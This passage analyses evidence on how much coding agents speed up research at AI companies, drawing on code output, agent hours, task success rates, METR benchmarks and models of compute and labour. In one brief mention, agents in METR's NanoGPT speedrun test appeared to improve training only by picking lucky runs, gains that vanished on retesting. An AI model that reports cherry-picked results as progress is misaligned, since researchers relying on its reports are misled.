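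Kwa replies that the timing does not fit a large effect from padding. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output reached 2.5 times the old level, and users have not found later models much wordier. He therefore attributes most of the rise from 2.5 to 8 times the old level to additional functions. Even if the entire rise to 2.5 times had been padding, the remaining 3.2-fold increase would give a speedup of 1.8 in the simple model.

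But the later rise may also include some padding. Kwa notes that researchers who produce code very quickly may no longer have time to read it and cut the unnecessary parts. However, Anthropic says many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. These are impressions of overall quality, though, and nobody has published a comparison of the length of Anthropic code that performs the same function.

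### Code that adds little

People may also write working code that does little for research. Besides the diagrams of project tasks mentioned earlier, Kwa has seen colleagues at METR build a web interface for watching long-running agents and redo a project's entire statistical method as a single sanity check. These are Cadillac tasks, which people take on because AI has made them quick to do.

His formulas already allow for some of this. In the simple model, eight times the code is worth only 2.83 times as much research, because each extra piece of code adds less than the one before. A further discount is justified only if people write more low-value code than the formulas predict.

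Before the eightfold figure appeared, Redwood Research guessed that engineers whose AI wrote 90 percent of their code would gain less than a factor of 2, because AI lets people easily produce a lot of very low-value code. A reader objected that code has to pass quality checks before anyone merges it. Merged code probably does exclude many throwaway scripts, so it is a better measure than all code written. But reviewers usually check whether code works and whether others can maintain it, so they may well approve a well-written dashboard even if nobody needs it.

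### Time spent on the wrong work

The models' estimates of the value of code depend partly on how much time people choose to spend on it, so the estimates will be wrong if people choose badly. Kwa accepts that AI may have made coding more fun, and that people may do more of it for that reason. He also mentions the perception gap in METR's early 2025 trial, but attributes it partly to inexperience with AI, which does not apply to Anthropic's staff.

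Suppose that, in a variant of the worked example, coding becomes 5.3 times faster and researchers respond by coding for 30 hours a week instead of 20. They produce eight times as much code but only half as much other work. At an elasticity of 1, the speedup is the square root of 8 × 0.5, which is 2. If they had kept to 20 hours of coding, they would have produced less code but had a speedup of 2.3. Someone who saw only the eightfold increase in code and assumed that the researchers divided their time well would infer a speedup of 2.83 instead of 2.

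Readers of Kwa's post raised the same difficulty about bottlenecks. Kwa reasons that people would not produce eight times as much code unless it was useful, so code must be able to replace other work to some degree. A sceptic who believes that code cannot replace good ideas could explain the same line count by saying that people are producing too much code.

One reader also suggested that staff have an incentive to merge code because it is a visible sign of productivity. Anthropic says it does not reward people for how many lines they write. That removes the most obvious incentive, but people may still care about a number their colleagues can see.

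### Whose code it is

The eightfold figure is total output divided by the number of active contributors, whom Anthropic defines as everyone who has merged code in the past twelve months. If salespeople start merging code, they join this group and lower the average unless they write more than a typical engineer. The average would be too high if occasional contributors had stopped coding and dropped out of the count, but Kwa thinks this is unlikely.

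A mean can also hide large differences between people. If nine out of ten contributors merged as much code as before and the tenth merged 71 times as much, perhaps by running many agents at once, mean output would still be eight times as high. The simple model would give the tenth person a speedup of 8.4 and the others none, for an average speedup of about 1.7. The real distribution is surely less lopsided, but any unevenness lowers the true average speedup, because doubling a person's code less than doubles their research.

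Not all contributors work on research, either. One reader argued that most of the new code is probably for products such as Claude Code, which help Anthropic win customers but do little for its research. Kwa acknowledges that the research speedup would be lower if the gains were concentrated in other jobs. If researchers' own code output had risen fivefold, the simple model would give a speedup of 2.2 for them.

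### Gains and losses outside coding

Most of the objections so far would lower the estimate, but the assumption that AI helps only with coding probably makes it too low. Kwa calculates that if AI made all other research work 1.3 times faster, the simple model's speedup would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

He takes the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026 as a sign that AI helps with more than code. Anthropic later said the question it had asked them concerned output on projects they would have worked on regardless, which is close to the uplift on old tasks. If coding was half of the old work and AI sped up nothing else, that uplift could not exceed 2, by Amdahl's law. So either AI was helping considerably with other work, coding took up much more than half of the old work, or staff overestimated their gain. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower than 4.

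AI can also slow other work down. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck now that staff produce so much more code. If reviewing and understanding AI's output made researchers 20 percent less productive in the rest of their work, the simple model would give 2.5. There is no good measurement of the net effect outside coding, but a gain seems more likely than a loss, given how widely people use AI for reading, writing and analysis.

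Some people who use agents every day find that ideas limit them more than code does. One commenter on Kwa's post wrote that coding agents let their team test more product ideas at lower cost, but that the team found good ones about as often as before. If research worked like this, much of the extra code would go into testing ideas that lead nowhere. Anthropic, by contrast, says its staff produce far more ideas and initiatives than the company can pursue. The two accounts are compatible if AI makes ideas plentiful but does not make good ones much easier to find, so that people still have to choose between them.

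### How much exaggeration it takes

In the simple model, the speedup is below 2 when M is below 4. That would be the case if the eightfold figure overstates the useful increase in code by more than a factor of 2 in total. Kwa's own central estimate is that wordiness accounts for a factor of 1.83, which is most of that overstatement.

Nate Rush, who helped run METR's developer trials, makes a similar point in a comment that Kwa includes with his analysis. Rush agrees that a speedup of 2 is plausible, but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single measure. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Rush estimates that the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times. The simple model would then give a speedup of about 1.6. Rush is also more worried than Kwa about which people the average covers.

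Kwa thinks the speedup could be below 2 only if wordiness, low-value code or poor use of time had very large effects and AI helped little outside coding. The effects on code don't seem to need to be that large, because Rush's moderate assumptions would be enough. The condition about other work matters more. If AI makes that work 1.3 times faster, the speedup stays above 2 until the useful increase in code falls to a factor of about 3. But this supports a higher speedup from AI as a whole, not Kwa's narrower claim that coding agents alone give more than 2.

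### Kwa's estimate and the data that would sharpen it

Kwa's central estimate for the gain from coding agents alone is a factor of about 2.5. This is near the middle of his results for low-stakes and high-stakes code, so it accounts for AI helping less with important code but makes little further adjustment for wordy code or wasted effort. On this evidence, 2.5 is a reasonable estimate for Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026, though anything from about 1.6 to 3 is plausible.

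Anthropic could narrow that range with records of how its researchers spend their time. The share of time they spent coding before AI would replace the assumed half, and comparing it with the current share would show the elasticity. If the share has not changed, the elasticity is close to 1. But the records would need a definition of coding, since researchers now spend much of that time directing agents and checking their work. One employee quoted by Anthropic had not personally written any code for about five months.

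Samples of old and new code would help to measure wordiness. One of Kwa's readers proposed having AI delete as many lines as possible from each sample without changing what the code does, then comparing how much remains. The same samples could show how much of the code is for research and how much for products. Figures for individual contributors would show whether a few people account for most of the increase. Experiments on a fixed task, like METR's pilot with two Claude models, avoid counting code but cover only the task the experimenter chooses.

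Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for the assessment published in November 2026, but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Publishing that evidence might not have settled the matter, because much of it had several plausible interpretations, according to METR.

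## Case studies and records of work inside AI companies

AI companies also keep records of how long their agents run, which tasks staff give them and how often the agents succeed. OpenAI and Anthropic published many of these figures in autumn 2026. The records cover parts of a researcher's job that counts of code miss, such as monitoring experiments and asking colleagues for help. But most of them show how much staff use AI, not how much that use helps, which is what a serial labour speedup depends on.

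### Agent hours

Until June 2026, agents at OpenAI ran for less total time than the research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day. A researcher would reach that figure by running four agents for a little over six hours each. The total includes subagents, which are agents that other agents start. OpenAI also found that a growing number of researchers had at least four agents running at once at some point in the day.

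Spending on agents rose even faster. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. OpenAI published a follow-up report in November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the October median as $2,400. This increase fits Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Part of it may come from researchers switching to more expensive models. Researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day in October, nearly ten times the median.

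Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, the agents Anthropic's employees direct themselves worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. Both ratios exclude agents that run entirely on their own. OpenAI's ratio for the same month was 3.1 to 1, but it is hard to believe that Anthropic's researchers got six times as much help, and the two companies may well count agent time differently.

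Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's agents produce "more than three days of research output" for each human day. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, objects that the figure measures only how long the agents run, not how much they produce. An agent that tries a dozen wrong fixes runs longer than one that finds the right fix at once, so better agents could lower the figure.

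### Code, experiments and requests for help

OpenAI found that its researchers contributed code faster in 2026 and ran more experiments. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. The increase coincided with greater use of Codex, but OpenAI notes that its researchers also had much more computing power than in 2025. More computing power would allow more experiments even without help from AI, so the record does not show how much of the increase came from agents.

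OpenAI also classified what its researchers use agents for, measuring each kind of work in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In January, most tokens went to code for research and infrastructure. By August, token use had grown for every kind of work, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. Tokens are a rough guide to importance, since a routine script may use far more of them than a decision about what to study next.

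Some of the clearest signs that agents save people's time outside coding come from records of technical help at OpenAI. Several teams there held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted less in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel to which those requests moved. Kwa's estimate from code output assumed that AI sped up only coding. He thinks this assumption probably makes the estimate too low, and these records support his view. OpenAI has not published how many hours the change saved.

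### Human attention as the bottleneck

Wilmers and colleagues combined records of Claude use with employees' output data, calendars, surveys and 17 interviews. They concluded that people's attention now limits how much agents can get done. In interactive sessions, agents spent about 80 percent of the time waiting for a person to respond. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

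An employee in this position who starts twice as many agents will mostly have more agents waiting. That may not matter much, because an idle agent costs far less than an idle employee. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. But when employees' attention is scarce, agent hours can grow much faster than useful work.

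Employees have responded with what the study calls meta-work, such as building tools to track agents and checking on their progress. Its share rose from 10 to 22 percent. If that is a share of working time, 78 percent of the week is left for everything else, and AI must make people about 1.3 times as productive in that time before they gain anything. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that the median employee also spends 20 percent more time in meetings than a year ago. Agents may not be the cause. 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the study, notes that Anthropic tripled in size over the past year, and larger companies tend to need more meetings.

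Despite the bottleneck, engineers each made 5.1 times as many commits (saved sets of code changes) as in December 2025, by the study's count. Commits are a different measure from merged lines, which rose eightfold, but they have the same weakness as evidence of value. Wilmers and colleagues also compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who did not. Adopters added much more code afterwards, and their coworkers deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than human-written code. This is some evidence that the extra code isn't bad, though code that nobody uses may also be left unchanged. Wilmers and colleagues warn that engineers did not adopt agents at random times. Someone about to start a large programming project has a good reason to adopt an agent that week, and would have written more code anyway.

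### How often agents succeed without help

OpenAI went beyond counting hours and estimated how often agents complete the tasks researchers give them. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need for each, and used an AI classifier to judge from the outcome whether the agent had succeeded. The figures in the November report count only tasks the agent finished without a person stepping in.

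| Estimated time for a person | Unaided success, March 2026 | Unaided success, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided 79 percent of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time when writing the code that runs finished models for users. An average across all tasks therefore depends a good deal on which tasks researchers delegate.

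OpenAI's September report excluded tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. This probably removed many tasks where success is a matter of judgement, such as deciding what a surprising result means, so the remaining tasks may suit agents unusually well. The time bands are estimates. If they are too high, some tasks in the two-to-four-hour band would take a person only one hour.

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents, so the rise in the success rate from 23 to 46 percent may not be due to better models alone. For example, if agents succeed on 60 percent of the easy tasks in a band and 10 percent of the hard ones, and a quarter of the delegated tasks are easy, their overall success rate is about 23 percent. If researchers learn which tasks suit agents and the easy share grows to three quarters, the rate rises to about 48 percent without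 any improvement in the models.

Success rates can also hide improvement in the models, because researchers who come to trust agents may give them harder problems. OpenAI reports that its staff increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks, so this may well be happening. Grouping tasks by length removes only part of the effect, because two tasks that would each take a person three hours can differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent. OpenAI could separate the effect of harder tasks from that of better models by running the March and October models on the same sample of tasks.

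The unaided rate also leaves out much of the help that agents give. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. A researcher who spends ten minutes correcting an agent on a six-hour task still saves most of a working day. But an unaided success saves little if the researcher then spends four hours checking it.

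### Real tasks and benchmark tasks

The technologist and author Ramez Naam argues that the tasks AI completes in real work are far shorter than benchmark trends suggest. The benchmark measure is METR's time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and found the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. The horizon was around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

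Continuing that trend for the 18 months to October 2026 gives a horizon of about 11 hours. In real work, however, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses for its benchmark results to the two October figures gives a horizon of a little over two hours, about a fifth of the benchmark trend's figure. Someone who assumed from the trend that researchers could hand over a full day's work with even odds of success would overestimate how much time they save.

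The two horizons differ partly because they measure different things. An agent that needs one correction counts as a failure in OpenAI's figures, though it may save nearly as much time as one that needs none. METR's tasks also have to be self-contained so that people and models can attempt them under the same conditions, while a researcher's request may depend on conversations the agent never saw. Naam's point still holds for estimating a speedup, because researchers work under the messier conditions.

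A better reply is that the real-work figures grew quickly. In October, agents succeeded on 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, whereas in March they succeeded on 23 percent of tasks half as long. The length of task they could do at a given success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's original trend. Unless changes in delegation caused this rise, the benchmarks overstate what agents can do in a company today but are a fair guide to how quickly that is changing.

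Benchmark horizons this long are also uncertain. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set to 228 tasks, of which only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. It soon found that the best models had nearly exhausted even the larger set. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, described these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

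### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's research and development.

The word "leads" comes from a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, for work without AI, to AL5, for work that AI does with no human involvement. It refers to AL4, at which AI can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Below AL4 are levels at which AI collaborates with people or only assists them. As of August, AI at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work Anthropic measured, but none of that work had reached AL5.

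To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and documents for July. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, of which 378 were the most detailed. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. A second copy can catch careless mistakes, but if Claude tends to overrate its own part in the work, both copies probably do so.

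The share was below 1 percent in February, so it rose more than 26-fold in six months. The usefulness of AI may have grown much less. A task counts only once AI leads it rather than collaborates on it, and a modest improvement in the models could have been enough to tip many tasks that were close to that threshold in February. The measure also describes the work staff were doing in July, when they already had AI, and some of this will be work that nobody would have done by hand.

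### Why these figures do not convert into a speedup

Agent hours and AI's share of the work don't measure how much time AI saves a researcher. Three invented researchers illustrate this. Without AI, each would spend 40 hours on a project, half of it on coding. Now AI leads all of their coding. Anna spends 4 hours per project directing agents and checking their code. Ben uses the same agents on a more delicate system and spends 14 hours directing them and checking and repairing their code. Carla works like Anna, but her agents run twice as fast.

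| | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours directing agents and checking code | 4 | 14 | 4 |
| Hours of other work | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total hours per project | 24 | 34 | 24 |
| Agent hours per human hour | 3.1 | 3.1 | 1.55 |
| Share of the original work that AI leads | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Serial labour speedup | 1.67 | 1.18 | 1.67 |

Anna and Ben have the same agent hours and the same share of AI-led work, but her speedup is 1.67 and his is 1.18. Carla has half as many agent hours as Anna but the same speedup. The speedup depends on how much human time each project still takes, which neither of the published figures (agent hours and share of AI-led work) measures.

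Treating agents as extra staff does not solve the problem, because it assumes that an hour of agent time is worth exactly an hour of an employee's time. On that assumption, six agent hours per human hour would give Anthropic the equivalent of seven times its staff. With the exponent of 0.7 used earlier, this would be a serial speedup of about 3.9, and the ratio of 19 to 1 in research would give about 8. But an hour of agent time can be worth much more than an employee's hour, since agents write code faster than people do, or nothing if the agent fails.

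Anthropic's 26 percent is compatible with a similarly wide range of speedups. If it is a share of the hours people worked before AI, supervising takes no time, and AI helps with nothing else, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 1 / 0.74, or 1.35. If AI also makes the other 74 percent of the work twice as fast, the speedup is 2.7. If the 26 percent is mostly work that was not worth doing by hand, it could add almost nothing to the speedup.

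### Estimating the hours behind finished code

Another approach is to estimate how long finished work would have taken without AI. Epoch AI did this for the changes that 41 core contributors merged into the public code of OpenAI's Codex between April 2025 and mid-June 2026. Three AI models read a description of each change and a sample of the code, then estimated how many hours an experienced engineer who already knew the project would need to make the same change alone. Epoch AI took the middle estimate and divided the hours evenly among the days the contributor had worked on the change. It excluded code copied in from elsewhere.

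| Quarter | Days with merged work | Days worth 12 hours or more | Days worth 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

By the second quarter of 2026, contributors merged code that would have taken more than 24 hours of unaided work on about one day in twelve (last column), which nobody could do in a day without help. The large gains were concentrated in a minority of days. On three quarters of the days, the merged code would have taken less than 12 hours, which a person might manage in a long day without help.

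The size of the estimates is less certain than the trend. The three models ranked the changes in largely the same order, but for the median change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI also inferred the working days from the dates on which contributors saved their code, so someone who worked on a change for three days and saved it only on the last would appear to have done everything in one day. As with any measure of time saved on current work, the hours are only an upper bound on the gain.

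Epoch AI adapted its method from METR's analysis of coding-agent transcripts, which gave time-saving factors of about 1.5 to 13 for seven of METR's own staff. A transcript records the whole exchange between a person and an agent, so the AI model judging it has access to failed attempts and work that never became part of a shared project. METR found that the judge's estimates were consistently within a factor of 2 to 3 of estimates by people. If the judge were consistently wrong by up to a factor of 3 in one direction, a measured factor of 4 could mean a true factor anywhere from 1.3 to 12. Random errors on single tasks would largely cancel out over many sessions, but a tendency to overestimate would not. Epoch AI warns that METR's check does not apply to its own figures, because its models were never given the transcripts.

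### The expenditure horizon

Both studies measure work done with AI by the hours it would have taken without it, so elaborate work of little use counts in full. METR has proposed a measure that counts only results, called the expenditure horizon. This is the budget at which an agent improves something as much as people would for the same money. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

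METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Two prolific contributors said in interviews that cutting the training time by 1 percent took about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500. METR then had AI agents try to improve on the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. It ran six separate attempts and spent more than $10,000 on agents and experiments.

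The horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains vanished when METR retested their final programs, because the agents had only picked out lucky runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements. At a horizon of $3,000, an agent has cut the training time by about 1.2 percent, an improvement that would have taken a person 20 hours.

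That is useful but small compared with the total effort people have put into the contest, and METR concludes that agents working alone do not dramatically speed up progress on NanoGPT. Running an agent a second time does not double its gain. METR compares this to picking apples from only the lower branches. Agents quickly find the improvements they can, then fall behind people, who can find others.

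The test may have been somewhat unfair to the agents. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks a better setup would be much cheaper, though it doubts this would change the horizons dramatically. Other problems could favour the agents. METR (2026) notes that relevant tricks may already be in the models' training data, and that training a tiny model differs from training a leading one. Some ideas carry over, such as Muon, a training method that began in the speedrun and was later used to train much larger models.

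METR tested agents alone, which is the main limitation for estimating a serial labour speedup. A researcher who chooses promising ideas and leaves the coding to an agent might make far faster progress than either could separately. METR's results are evidence against agents replacing researchers on this problem in mid-2026, but a large speedup for researchers who use agents is still possible.

### What researchers would give up to keep their agents

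OpenAI's November report includes a question close to the indifference test. OpenAI asked researchers what they would hypothetically give up to keep frontier coding agents, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount or 30 percent of its computing power.

If a team of six with these agents is as productive as a team of ten without them, the parallel labour speedup is 10 / 6, or about 1.7. Applying an exponent of 0.7 gives a serial speedup of about 1.4. This is surprisingly low, given that the researchers' agents were by then running for several times as long as the researchers themselves worked.

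The true speedup is probably higher. Few people like losing colleagues, and some respondents may have imagined falling back on older agents instead of no AI, which would leave out part of the benefit. But the answers would have to be very different to match the highest estimates. At the same exponent, a researcher with a serial speedup of 3 should be willing to give up 79 percent of the team, and one with a speedup of 10 should be willing to give up 96 percent.

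## From faster researchers to faster AI progress

OpenAI's researchers said they would give up a larger share of their team than of its computing power to keep their AI agents. Judging by their answers, a team depends on its computing power at least as much as on its people, so AI that speeds up only the people's work speeds up research by less than it speeds up that work.

### Greenblatt's formula

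In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that

algorithmic progress = (labour speedup)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45,

where 1 means no change. The exponents add up to 1, so multiplying both inputs by X multiplies progress by X. If compute does not change, a fourfold labour speedup gives 4^0.55, or about 2.15.

Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to more compute for training runs. Faster researchers affect only the first part, so

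overall progress = 2/3 × algorithmic progress + 1/3.

A fourfold labour speedup then makes overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the pace of overall progress requires algorithmic progress to be 2.5 times as fast, which takes a labour speedup of 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3. Greenblatt's own estimate for Anthropic in April 2026 is a labour speedup of 1.55, which gives speedups of only 1.27 for algorithmic progress and 1.18 for overall progress.

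He is unsure of the exponents and considers 0.3 or 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible. He also trusts the formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold, because it assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute. If they are complements, extra labour soon runs short of experiments to work on. At an elasticity of 0.5, with the same weights, the formula becomes

algorithmic progress = 1 / (0.55 / labour speedup + 0.45).

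This has the same form as Amdahl's law, with experiments as the part that AI does not speed up. Even if researchers were infinitely fast, algorithmic progress would be only 2.2 times as fast, and overall progress 1.8 times as fast.

| Assumption | Algorithmic progress if labour is 4 times faster | Overall progress if labour is 4 times faster | Labour speedup that doubles overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
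| Labour exponent 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.35 | 21 |
| Labour exponent 0.55 | 2.15 | 1.75 | 5.3 |
| Labour exponent 0.7 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Weight 0.55, elasticity 0.7 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 8 |
| Weight 0.55, elasticity 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | None is enough |

The elasticity matters little for small speedups but more for large ones. A labour speedup of 1.55 makes algorithmic progress 1.27 times as fast at an elasticity of 1 and 1.24 times at 0.5. With a labour speedup of 10, progress is 3.5 times as fast at an elasticity of 1 and 2.0 times at 0.5.

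### Evidence on the exponents

OpenAI's researchers would give up a median of 40 percent of their team's people, or 30 percent of its compute, to keep their agents. This gives a rough check on the weights. If staff numbers count with an exponent of 0.7, as before, a team that loses 40 percent of its people keeps about 70 percent of its labour. Losing 30 percent of its compute also leaves 70 percent, so treating the two losses as equivalent implies equal exponents for labour and compute, close to Greenblatt's. But the two medians may reflect different people's answers, and a team may use some of its compute to run agents instead of experiments.

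*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) also uses an exponent of 0.5 for labour. It cites interviews for AI 2027 in which researchers thought they would progress 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of their compute. That corresponds to a compute exponent of about 0.22, leaving 0.78 for labour. At that exponent, a 3.2-fold labour speedup would double overall progress. However, people may find it easy to imagine coping with less compute and underestimate how many of their ideas came from large experiments.

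### How large a speedup would double the pace

Greenblatt's figure of about 5 is the lowest of three published or implied answers. He reads the model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, as requiring a labour speedup of about 8. A modest change in weights is enough to explain that difference. If algorithms supply half of overall progress instead of two thirds, Greenblatt's formula gives 7.4.

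The third answer, from Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, is much higher. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress by making staff more productive would require an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe". Staff had reported an uplift of about 4, so the required uplift is about 40. Greenblatt was very sceptical that this could refer to a serial labour speedup. On his weights, a labour speedup of 40 would make overall progress more than five times as fast.

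Anthropic did not publish the model behind its estimate, but several assumptions could produce such a figure. The model may give labour much less weight than Greenblatt does. If the labour exponent is 0.3 and half of progress comes from algorithms, labour must speed up 39-fold to double the pace of progress. Treating labour and compute as complements has a similar effect. With an elasticity of substitution slightly above 0.55 and Greenblatt's other weights, the required labour speedup is about 40-fold.

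The uplift may also refer to individual tasks, as the warning in the system card suggests. Suppose AI speeds up four fifths of the old work by a factor of 40 and does not speed up the rest. By Amdahl's law, labour as a whole speeds up by a factor of only about 4.5, which would nearly double overall progress under Greenblatt's weights. In that case he and Anthropic would hardly disagree. Greenblatt says he would accept the claim if it meant only that progress might double once a loosely worded survey gave an uplift of 40.

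Anthropic may also have been considering a longer period. Its threshold is roughly two years of progress in one year, and the system card mentions that returns to research effort diminish over time. Greenblatt's formula gives the pace at a single moment and deliberately leaves out diminishing returns. The text of the system card supports both the task reading and the longer period, so disagreement about how much research depends on compute probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 5 and 40.

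### Can researchers make do with fewer experiments?

More labour can replace some compute. Researchers with more time can choose experiments more carefully, find bugs before a run starts and test ideas on smaller models. But some ideas work only at large scale, and nobody can confirm those without large experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages in that period. If companies respond to such a change by buying much more compute per employee, compute and labour are substitutes. Their estimate was 2.58, well into the range for substitutes. With that elasticity and Greenblatt's weights, a labour speedup of about 4 would double overall progress.

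They also tried counting experiments close to the size of the largest models instead of raw compute. Because the largest models grew so quickly, the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, as they would if researchers could not do without them. The estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, making researchers faster without running more experiments would add nothing.

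Neither estimate is conclusive. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and for lack of data they assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption weakens the second estimate more, because it fixes the number of large experiments a company could run. An elasticity of exactly zero is also hard to believe, since it would mean that choosing experiments carefully has no value.

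Evidence from other sciences suggests strong bottlenecks. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, cites a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields that implies an elasticity of about 0.5 between different people's contributions in the typical field. He calculates that, at that elasticity, progress would become only 2.25 times as fast if machines accounted for a third of research spending and became infinitely productive at their present tasks. If they also took over a quarter of human research tasks, progress would be at most 4 times as fast, and if they took over nine tenths, at most 225 times as fast.

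Jones points out that a computer takes a minute to invert matrices that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. He expects fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as software design, to gain far more than fields that rely on experiments. AI research has features of both. Its experiments are software, and researchers can shrink many of them, but the largest still take a lot of time and money.

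### The slow corporation

Greenblatt and Lifland argue that large labour speedups would help a great deal. They start by asking what would happen if labour became much slower. They compare three imaginary companies with the same total compute, equal to 10 million H100s (Nvidia AI chips) running for a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
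| Employees | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of researchers | All about the present median | As at a leading company | All world-class |

AutomatedCorp represents a company that has automated its research with 200,000 AI researchers, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, so its 50 years of thinking fit into one calendar year. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore any advantage from running computers for longer, which limits the comparison to labour.

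Their first premise is that SlowCorp would achieve much less than NormalCorp, because its few employees would have only a week to decide how to use the same total compute. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's entire output in a tenth of its year or less.

The second premise is that going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp improves labour by at least as much as going from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. Working time grows fiftyfold in both cases. Staff numbers grow fivefold from SlowCorp to NormalCorp and fiftyfold from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp. The larger increase allows for the difficulty of coordinating a very large workforce.

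The third premise is that the present speed of human researchers isn't special. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people but have the same computers. To them, a company of ordinary humans would look like AutomatedCorp. The aliens would be wrong to conclude that faster researchers would barely help, and people who reason this way about AI may be making the same mistake. Together, the premises imply that AutomatedCorp would make algorithmic progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. Greenblatt's best guess is about twenty times.

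Someone who rejects this conclusion has to believe that researchers' present speed is just where extra speed stops helping much. With the staff exponents that Greenblatt and Lifland use, and leaving quality aside, labour changes by a factor of roughly 150 at each step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp. If the labour exponent is 0.55, SlowCorp is about 16 times slower than NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp about 16 times faster. An elasticity of 0.5 would fit the belief better, because SlowCorp would then be about 85 times slower but AutomatedCorp at most 2.2 times faster.

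This may be because companies choose how much to spend on staff and on computers, so they tend to end up where neither is very scarce. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat, where losing nearly all the water ruins the crop but a hundred times more water hardly helps. They reply that research compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, without making either input useless. They add that companies cannot simply buy people who think faster, so they have not chosen today's labour speed.

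The growth in compute is weaker evidence if large experiments matter most. Models have grown along with total compute, so a company may not be able to run more near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. This doesn't affect the reply about buying faster people.

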